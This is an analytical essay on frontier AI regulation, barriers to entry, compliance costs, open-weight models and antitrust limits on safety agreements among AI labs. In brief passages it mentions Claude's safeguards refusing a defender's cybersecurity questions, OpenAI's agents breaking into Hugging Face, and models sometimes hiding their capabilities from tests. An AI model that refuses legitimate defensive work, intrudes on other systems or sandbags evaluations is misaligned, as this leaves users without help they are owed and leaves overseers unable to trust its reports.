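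Amodei's requests about China are much more likely to hurt competitors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. He argues that this would protect the American lead and give American companies room to be careful. In the two-developer game, these measures are an attempt to weaken outsider C instead of persuading it to join. They would also hold back the makers of the cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so a company would ask for the same policy here whether it wanted coordination or a barrier to entry.

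### A floor under state law

Anthropic has become less willing to let federal law preempt state law. In its June framework, Anthropic accepted that Congress could displace state laws, but only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and only for the safety functions it covered. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have displaced some state rules. In the November essay, according to thezvi, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the new law.

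If he means it, Anthropic gives up two possible benefits of a federal law. A floor would not free it from stricter state laws, and compliance would not count as a defence in lawsuits. Neither concession reveals much about the effect on newcomers, who would also face the stricter state laws if those laws covered them.

Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists are asking for something different from what Amodei writes. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that they want Congress to regulate models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Sacks thinks a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" take on all the duties. Anthropic's public June framework uses the same figure, but it covers only developers with large revenue or research spending, and most start-ups have neither. The accusation would be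 serious if the lobbyists' text left that condition out, and publishing the text would show whether it does.

### OpenAI's answer on the same day

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* summarizes its two principles: the limits should rise over time, and a developer should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

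OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next word from ten equally likely options, and lower is better. Developers would have to use the same text and divide it into words the same way for their figures to be comparable. A threshold of this kind depends on the model rather than the size of the company, so a small firm would meet it only by building a model close to the frontier.

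The memo doesn't ask for a law. Parekh notes that it gives the government no role and includes no waiting period or enforcement. In the memo, OpenAI says it has been making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. That describes the coordination problem fairly, but the proposed remedy barely changes p, the chance of catching a cheat, or s, the penalty. It is also weaker than the mandatory rules the company called for in September. A company might publish a memo like this to persuade a new Congress that the industry could regulate itself, but two executives might also publish one simply to start a discussion.

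Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes stopping development. Incumbents have a reason not to want the strictest possible law, a total ban, because it would end their own main line of research along with everyone else's.

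### Why did the requests change?

Amodei says that the danger changed. In the June essay, he explains that Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Then Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at finding security flaws. This can't be the whole explanation, because he had already asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023. He also writes in the essay that the modest earlier measures "have felt like all that was possible", so by his own account he was also asking for what he thought he could get.

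Commercial position explains less of Anthropic's record. The company wanted outside testing when it was small, supported SB 1047 when it was growing, and wanted a power to block models when it was among the leaders. Its requests became more detailed as it grew, but their direction hardly changed. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) gives a reason to doubt Amodei's warnings: he was OpenAI's research director in 2019 when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. That may well be a reason for doubt, but it also shows that he worked at a company that held back a model for safety before there was much of a market to protect.

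OpenAI's positions on regulation have followed politics more closely. Altman proposed licensing in the spring of 2023, when senators of both parties were eager to regulate, and opposed requiring government approval in 2025, when the new administration was hostile to regulation. The company called for mandatory rules in September 2026, amid public anger over AI, though the Hugging Face attack could explain this just as well. New evidence of danger can't easily explain the 2025 change, because models had become more capable since 2023. Competition might explain it. DeepSeek had alarmed American developers in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, and two months later OpenAI suggested banning some Chinese models in a submission to the White House.

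The midterm elections make the November proposals harder to judge. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, though any bill would need President Trump's signature. Opposing preemption is easier for Amodei now that its main supporters are losing control of Congress, but he also opposed it in 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses and the White House.

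### The critics have interests too

Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, an account he disputed. Investors in young companies usually gain from light rules, because a start-up that spends less on compliance can spend more on growth. Andreessen Horowitz has the same interest, but it has also invested in OpenAI and would profit from a real barrier to entry that protected OpenAI. Andrew Ng, another early critic, runs a fund that builds AI start-ups.

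Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer. Parekh writes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Parekh also explains that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips. Capability thresholds would hurt Nvidia less. The export controls that Amodei wants would reduce its sales in China whichever kind of pacing Congress chose.

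Companies that publish their models' weights have the most to fear from a law on releasing models, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Yann LeCun made his accusation of regulatory capture while he worked for Meta, then the best-known publisher of open weights. Chinese developers would gain from looser American export rules. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

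None of this makes the accusations false, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't make its warnings false. Some critics have no obvious commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is probably sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf's best argument is that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. He is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asks governments in the September essay to make evaluators compulsory.

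The American Conservative adds that METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. The magazine also notes that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A ban on financial ties between a developer and its evaluator wouldn't clearly cover this connection, so a law would need a broader definition of independence. If evaluators with such ties were easy on Anthropic and hard on its rivals, the rule would become a barrier to entry. METR's published finding that Anthropic was speeding up is some evidence that METR is not going easy on the company.

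Critics who oppose safety laws mainly because they harm small firms should have little objection to a law that leaves small firms alone. New York's RAISE Act is aimed at large developers, but in November 2025 Leading the Future chose the state assemblyman who sponsored it, Alex Bores, as the first candidate it would oppose.

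## Would the resulting rules shut out newcomers?

The AI safety laws passed so far require very little of small developers. California and New York apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Europe applies its heaviest ones only to models that cost millions of dollars to train. Newcomers have more to fear from rules that Congress hasn't written yet and from any restrictions on the open-weight models many of them build on.

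### From promise to law

California's SB 53 made a voluntary practice mandatory with few changes. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the state then required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Seoul promise carried no penalty, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, though that is a small sum for Google.

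A company that writes its own rules can make them easy to comply with. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. If he is right, requiring such reports would do little to improve safety or to keep newcomers out.

In Europe, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act until the EU adopts a formal standard. The penalties are heavier than California's. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 million, the maximum is 30% of that revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm would probably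 pay much less, but investors may still take the maximum into account.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 may be the next promise to become law. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The accord describes four layers of control, which some companies could build much more easily than others.

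| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What a 30-person developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Monitoring tools, and somebody to watch them |
| Internal checks | Empower a team to confirm that the controls work and that faults get fixed | People who didn't build the controls |
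| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | An evaluator with time for a small client |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive the reports | Directors from outside the company |

Nobody can enforce the accord's commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. AI Central, a newsletter hostile to the signatories, adds that the 308-word text contains no deadlines and no consequences for companies that ignore it.

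The signatories also accepted, in a line quoted by The Western Journal, that legislators or regulators might sensibly make the four layers compulsory later. Until then, the companies will meet to set standards and best practices. AI Central argues that the signatories have in effect written the rules in advance, since they already run all four layers, while mid-sized competitors and open-weight developers would have to build them from nothing. That fairly describes who would start ahead, but legislators would still have to turn "robust internal controls" into something an inspector could check and decide which developers to cover. The accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and if Congress kept to that scope, most start-ups would be left out.

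An executive order issued the same day told the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard. If Congress later used that term in a statute, the definition would determine which companies had to hire the auditors and outside directors.

Amodei openly calls Anthropic's voluntary measures first steps towards following the legislation he proposes, and he hopes to formalize them over time. If that legislation passes, Anthropic will have had months of practice at complying before any competitor has to begin. But it will also have paid for that practice, and competitors can copy whatever worked.

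### Which firms each law covers

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It must then publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Only a large frontier developer, one whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, uses much the same computation and revenue thresholds.

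The New York legislature first passed a version that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The switch to a revenue test helps companies like Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. A spending test would have covered such a company as soon as it trained a large enough model, even if it had no revenue.

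The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, images or video. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the provider can argue that it doesn't. The Act's preamble says small firms should have simpler ways to comply, but a small firm with a very large model still has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

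These thresholds are easier to judge in dollars. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. At the same rate, reaching California's threshold costs about $140 million, and 10²⁷ operations cost about $1.4 billion. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

The table applies the laws to three invented companies, the second of which roughly resembles Cohere or Mistral.

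| | Start-up | Mid-sized developer | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | $400 million | $60 billion |
| Largest model | An open-weight model that it adapts with 10²³ operations | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| SB 53 | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| EU AI Act | Usually none as a model provider | Documentation, copyright and systemic-risk duties | The same as the mid-sized developer |

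The start-up is exempt in Europe because of a rule about adapting existing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the start-up could spend over $4 million on computing before reaching that threshold.

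Mid-sized developers are the worst affected, and only in Europe. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, released Mistral Large 2 in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. An American company of the same size has no obligations under California's law. This is hard to reconcile with the view that incumbents wrote the thresholds, since Google and OpenAI are above all of them.

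If the mid-sized developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would come under SB 53's lighter duties. It would have spent about $280 million on that training run, so a published report and an incident telephone line would add little to its costs. It would also need the framework once its revenue passed $500 million. That would be a real but modest added burden, because the law lets the company decide how demanding its framework is.

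A threshold set in computing operations becomes cheaper to cross as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million run would cost $35 million in four years, and many more start-ups could afford it. The American revenue threshold would still exempt them from the framework duty. In Europe they would depend on the Commission, which can raise the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. In 2030, whether officials have updated the rules to reflect cheaper computing could matter more to newcomers than the number lawmakers first chose.

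### What compliance costs

Official cost estimates exist for a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk applications. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it calculated that an application worth about €170,000, such as a program for screening job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. The total is 5% to 9% of the product's value, but the same amount would be negligible for a model that cost a billion dollars to train. These estimates can't be reliably applied to frontier models, which need different tests, but they show that even a small fixed cost can be a significant burden on a small product.

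The cost estimates for frontier models are informal. In a dispute on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Scott Alexander, who writes about AI and other subjects, defends an estimate that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add 1 to 2% to costs. The testing itself might add only 0.1%. People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from other sources, including complexity and personnel. The blog objects that even the 1 to 2% estimate assumes evaluators' work can stay separate from everyone else's, which it thinks isn't true of any organisation. It argues that researchers would have to wait for answers, explain themselves and reschedule, and that the company would try fewer ideas.

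The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly favour large companies. A laboratory with thousands of employees has more people to coordinate, but in a start-up the only engineer who understands the training code may also be the only person who can answer the evaluator's questions, in which case training stops while she answers them.

Embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have six members. If each member cost $400,000 a year, about what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, the fees for a team would be roughly $2.4 million a year. That is about 0.2% of the cost of the $1.4 billion training run and nearly 6% of the cost of the mid-sized developer's $42 million run. An extra 6% would be a burden for the mid-sized developer but would probably not drive it out of business.

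Anthropic's own preparations suggest a much larger cost. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. At $400,000 each, 100 people cost $40 million a year, or 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The same amount would be a tenth of the mid-sized developer's revenue.

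No law requires this. But under the last of Amodei's five principles, the government could stop a model whose safety and security didn't match its capabilities. A newcomer that reached the frontier would then need something like Anthropic's defences before it had Anthropic's income, while a company that stayed a year behind would need much less. The burden would therefore fall on the few ambitious entrants that could threaten the leaders. This is a better argument that the rules would exclude newcomers than the usual one about tiny start-ups. The counterargument is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is its maker's first.

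Approval could also cause expensive delays. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process based on how the United States certifies aircraft. The developer first applies for permission to train a model, setting out its schedule, the capabilities it expects and its security measures. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. The developer then runs the experiments, and if the results are good enough, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may release the model. Much of this happens during training, when a newcomer would have nothing to sell anyway. The wait after training is the expensive part. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would spend $60 million if that wait lasted six months.

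According to the proposal, there would be few applicants, because a frontier model already cost over $100 million to train in 2024, and a regulator with few applicants could be quick. The proposal still lists the burden on American innovation among its five main difficulties. Its history of drug regulation gives some reason to worry about delays. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it extended this to 180. The agency in charge of Amodei's plan could also extend its waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

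### Sacks and the small model

David Sacks answered Amodei's second essay on the day it appeared. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and could give better-funded laboratories an edge. By the figures above, that threshold would cover a $14 million training run, which a start-up could afford after one good funding round.

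A fixed cost per model would suit a laboratory that sells one flagship model to millions of customers, but it would ruin a firm that makes many small custom models, such as one for each of twenty hospitals. If the firm spent $50,000 adapting an open-weight model for each hospital and then had to pay $2.4 million to have each one evaluated, it would spend $1 million on adapting the models and $48 million on evaluations.

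That would happen only if the law counted the original developer's computing as the start-up's own, which existing laws mostly don't. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer has itself used or plans to use, and the European guidelines have their one-third rule. Anthropic's published framework adds a test of revenue or research spending. Sacks's warning therefore doesn't describe existing laws well, but it is a good reason to read a federal bill's definitions closely. A federal law could still replace the existing laws and drop their exemptions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft would have displaced so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

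In September Sacks complained that Amodei and Altman wanted evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). According to Mynavi News, Amodei's five principles address companies at or near the frontier, so their effect on newcomers depends heavily on how near a company must be to count. A post from Anthropic's side of the August argument with Sacks, archived by The Code, says that the testing Anthropic has urged on the government is more rigorous for frontier models than for others, and that the company's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models while others caught up. It adds that Anthropic objected to the threshold in SB 1047, which was lower than the $500 million in SB 53.

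Rules like that would help challengers until they caught up. The post says they would also help open-weight developers, and concedes that they would hurt the frontier labs' business.

In the same September post, Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. If they are, a rule limited to the frontier would burden two companies that can easily afford it. The Townhall column that reprints his post later calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in the country. Both descriptions could be accurate if the first applies to the frontier and the second to the whole market, but then a rule could suppress competition only if it covered companies below the frontier.

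The argument for a lower compute threshold is that small models can be dangerous too. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would produce a model as capable as one that took nearly 3 × 10²⁶ in 2023. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, and a model trained with that much computing today should be far more capable. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous with much less. A threshold of 10²⁷ would exempt nearly every newcomer, but it would also exempt all of these models.

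*Certified Safe* raises the possibility of the opposite mistake, that a computing threshold may fail to filter out large models that are perfectly safe. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A cheap first test would help with both mistakes. A model that did badly at tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks could skip everything else, and the firm with twenty hospitals would mostly be testing the same underlying model anyway. Somebody would have to keep the test up to date, and it would need generous safety margins because models can sometimes hide what they can do.

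### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer cannot meet some safety duties, however much it spends. Exempting small firms doesn't solve this, because the rules would still cover the large developers that publish the best weights.

| Duty | Company that runs the model on its own servers | Company that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Tests the model with its safeguards | Has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards |
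| Report incidents | Can see much of what users do | Learns mainly what users choose to tell it |
| Correct a fault | Changes the model for everybody | Publishes a new version while old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Cannot recall the copies |

Legislators can evidently write duties that open-weight developers are able to meet, and current law makes some allowance for them. The AI Act exempts open-source models from part of the paperwork unless they pass the systemic-risk threshold. SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to switch a model off. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, included that requirement, but amendments limited it to copies that the developer still controlled.

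A power to block releases is harder to reconcile with open weights. If a regulator approves a hosted model by mistake, the developer can withdraw it the same day. Open weights cannot be recalled once released, so a careful regulator would reasonably demand more evidence before approving them. Open-weight models would then arrive later than their closed competitors, or not at all.

Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison, who blogs about AI. But it has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. In July 2026 Sacks argued on the All-In podcast that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would have much the same effect as a ban. He gave the examples of Thinking Machines, the start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, and the coding company Cursor, which had both started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight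 model, and trained it further on their own data. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he thought such a policy would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

The examples show how a rule can hurt a company it doesn't cover. Thinking Machines could be exempt from every duty in SB 53 and still lose access to the model it builds on. Although American law can't easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, it can stop an American bank from buying a product based on them. American newcomers would be the firms most exposed to such a rule.

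Restricting open weights could also reduce safety in some ways. The American Conservative recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company couldn't use Claude to decode the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. It instead used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without those safeguards. Attackers would also benefit from such a model, so the episode is a clearer argument for giving defenders better access than for giving everyone open weights.

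Rules would do less damage if they restricted an open-weight model only when it is more dangerous than what people can already download. Blocking a second model of equal ability protects almost nobody. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, so such a rule would not affect most releases. It would apply to an open-weight developer that overtook the leading laboratories, which is when those laboratories would most want that developer stopped.

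### Who would do the evaluating

Amodei's plan lets either government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. If an agency tested at public expense, a small developer would avoid the fixed fee and would only have to wait and commit staff time. If developers had to find private evaluators, the shortage of qualified people could matter more than the price. If twelve covered developers each needed a team of six evaluators, they would need 72 researchers who could understand a frontier model, and the laboratories want to hire much the same people. A newcomer might have to wait behind Google for an evaluator even if the regulator were ready to review it.

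Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative makes the same charge, based on METR's funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It doesn't say how large that funding is, and it also reports METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. The funding is consistent with that statement, because Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company. METR's policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an AI company pays its own evaluator, but it doesn't rule out donors with personal ties to that company.

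There is no sign so far that METR judges other companies more harshly than Anthropic. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. But METR hasn't yet had to judge a small competitor whose release depended on the result. Letting such a competitor choose another licensed evaluator would be a simple protection.

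Anthropic's connection with Accenture is more direct. The American Conservative describes the $1 billion that Anthropic is to spend over five years as payment to Accenture for evaluating Anthropic, while Tom's Guide describes it as an investment in AI safety alongside the firm. Either way, Accenture does business with the company it evaluates. Company auditors have always worked this way, which has produced both competent audits and some famous failures. Anthropic's proposal to have a system rate and assign evaluators would reduce the danger. Assignment would also help small developers, since a large laboratory couldn't outbid them for the best team.

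An evaluator that works with competing laboratories learns many of their secrets. A leading laboratory can negotiate over what evaluators see, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. A start-up whose only advantage is a training technique may have less bargaining power and more to lose from a leak. *Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator secure its information and staff, partly to protect competition.

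### Are newcomers still arriving?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks competition among AI labs is healthy. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called it "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models almost every week from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He wouldn't say whether four or five large labs were enough, but he said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, which was a good sign regardless of how many labs remained.

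*Certified Safe*, by contrast, describes rising costs. The most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million in 2024, and on that trend it would reach $1 billion by 2027. The two accounts differ because matching last year's best model gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, while beating this year's gets more expensive. A newcomer can therefore enter quite easily a little behind the leaders, where most of the laws don't apply, but entering at the frontier takes about a billion dollars.

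In Broadband Breakfast's account of his August remarks, Ferguson saw the main antitrust risk in chips, power and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze AI developers. AI Central claims that he has called the laboratories' safety campaign a moat against competitors, but it gives no source.

New AI companies have kept entering the market since the first White House commitments. xAI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines in 2025. Some companies have also left. Inflection signed the commitments in July 2023, and by the following spring Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. No safety law applied to Inflection. It had a good model and many chips but couldn't find enough paying customers, which suggests that newcomers to this market usually fail for lack of customers.

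These new entrants show that voluntary promises didn't close the market, but not what binding rules would do, because most of those rules are too new to judge or don't exist. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Models that were on sale in Europe before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Amodei's five principles aren't yet a bill. Investors who funded start-ups in 2025 expected light regulation, so their investments are weak evidence of whether they would have paid for a licence to train.

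Expectations of a law can also distort entry figures before it passes. Investors who feared a licensing law might stop funding frontier start-ups years earlier, and the law itself would then seem to have had no effect. Or founders might hurry to release a model before the deadline, causing entry to rise and then fall. Waiting for more data won't help much if hardly any companies are near the thresholds. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, two failures in a year could be bad luck.

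A single well-documented case may be more informative than the totals. Eventually a developer the size of Cohere or Mistral will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and pass $500 million in revenue. Its accounts and release dates would show how much it spent on the new duties, and whether it held back a model or raised less money because of them.

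## Is an agreement to slow AI development an illegal cartel?

A cartel limits what its members produce, while a barrier to entry limits who can enter the market. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release only one new model a year each, they would be acting like a cartel even if newcomers could enter freely. A law requiring a $50 million audit before any release would be a barrier to entry even if the three companies kept competing as hard as before.

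American law treats a cartel very differently from a joint campaign for legislation. A cartel is illegal under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, even if its members have a good motive. But in a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned together for laws to hurt truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if they want it in order to harm a rival. AI developers can therefore generally lobby for a barrier to entry, whatever their motive.

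A cartel and a barrier to entry can also make each other more profitable. Suppose two incumbents each make $10 billion a year while racing, and slowing down together would save each $3 billion a year on training. A newcomer would take $2 billion a year from each if they kept racing, but $6 billion if they slowed down, because its models would compare better with theirs. A safety rule that cost each incumbent $1 billion a year would keep the newcomer out.

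| Yearly profit of each incumbent, in billions of dollars | The newcomer enters | The rule keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 8 | 9 |
| Both slow down | 7 | 12 |

Each incumbent loses $1 billion from the slowdown alone, gains $1 billion from the rule alone, and gains $4 billion from the two together. But a strong outsider would also break up a pact among developers who sincerely feared a disaster. So asking for both the slowdown and the rule doesn't prove a bad motive, though it is a good reason to look closely at the terms of each.

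### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it might apply to AI labs.

A plaintiff first has to prove that separate firms made an agreement, so Anthropic's delay to pretraining raises no problem under section 1 if Anthropic decided on it alone. Felstead's harder example is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and then there would be an agreement.

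The court then decides how to judge the agreement. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are automatically illegal, whatever the firms' reasons. The court judges most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, and the firms can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making products better or cheaper. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

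It is hard to defend an agreement on safety grounds under this test because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that courts applying the rule of reason should consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the industry, because Congress had already answered that second question and only Congress could make an exception.

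AI developers who said that racing makes them careless would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers. An unsafe bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer, but this didn't save the society's rule. So the developers would struggle to distinguish their case by saying that an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought the model, whereas the engineers' clients could weigh price against quality. They would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, perhaps by giving customers a measure of safety they can use to compare models. That argument would defend a common test fairly well, but it would be a poor defence of a slowdown.

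### Four possible agreements

Sharing warnings about attacks is the safest of the four. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Anthropic told OpenAI how to recognise such accounts, OpenAI could block them without learning anything about Anthropic's prices or plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. A legal analysis on Mondaq says that this statement covered technical details, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

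Threat sharing becomes riskier if the warnings reveal customers or release dates, or if the developers agree on which customers to refuse. A start-up wrongly suspected of copying a model could then lose all its suppliers at once. Lawyers call such an agreement a boycott, and it can be illegal even if each company could legally refuse the customer on its own.

The companies have been cautious about sharing even technical information. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Felstead suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

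Common tests are usually lawful too, though competitors can misuse them. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing a plastic alternative. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a jury's verdict against the largest steel producer stand. An AI test that only closed models could pass would raise the same suspicion. Developers would face less legal risk if they published the results and each decided for itself how to respond to a bad one.

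A joint release delay is harder to defend because it keeps a product from customers. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which developers want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their models but fear losing ground to rivals. If four of them agreed on 90 days, customers might get every new model two months later. The reason for a delay and its length would matter a lot. Suppose researchers found a flaw in all four companies' models, and the companies agreed to wait two weeks while they repaired it together. The delay would support the joint repair and end when they finished. An open-ended promise to release models more slowly would not support any joint project of this kind.

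A cap on training looks most like a cartel's production quota. If each developer agreed to use no more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, all of them would save money, and they would probably have to share their training plans to check for cheating. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a similar agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. A court might hesitate to call an agreement as unfamiliar as a training cap automatically illegal, but even under the rule of reason the developers would have to show that it helped competition.

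The legal risk therefore rises with how much an agreement restrains development. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings is probably lawful and doesn't slow any lab down. A training cap might slow development, but it would be very hard to defend in court.

### Who thinks the companies need a waiver

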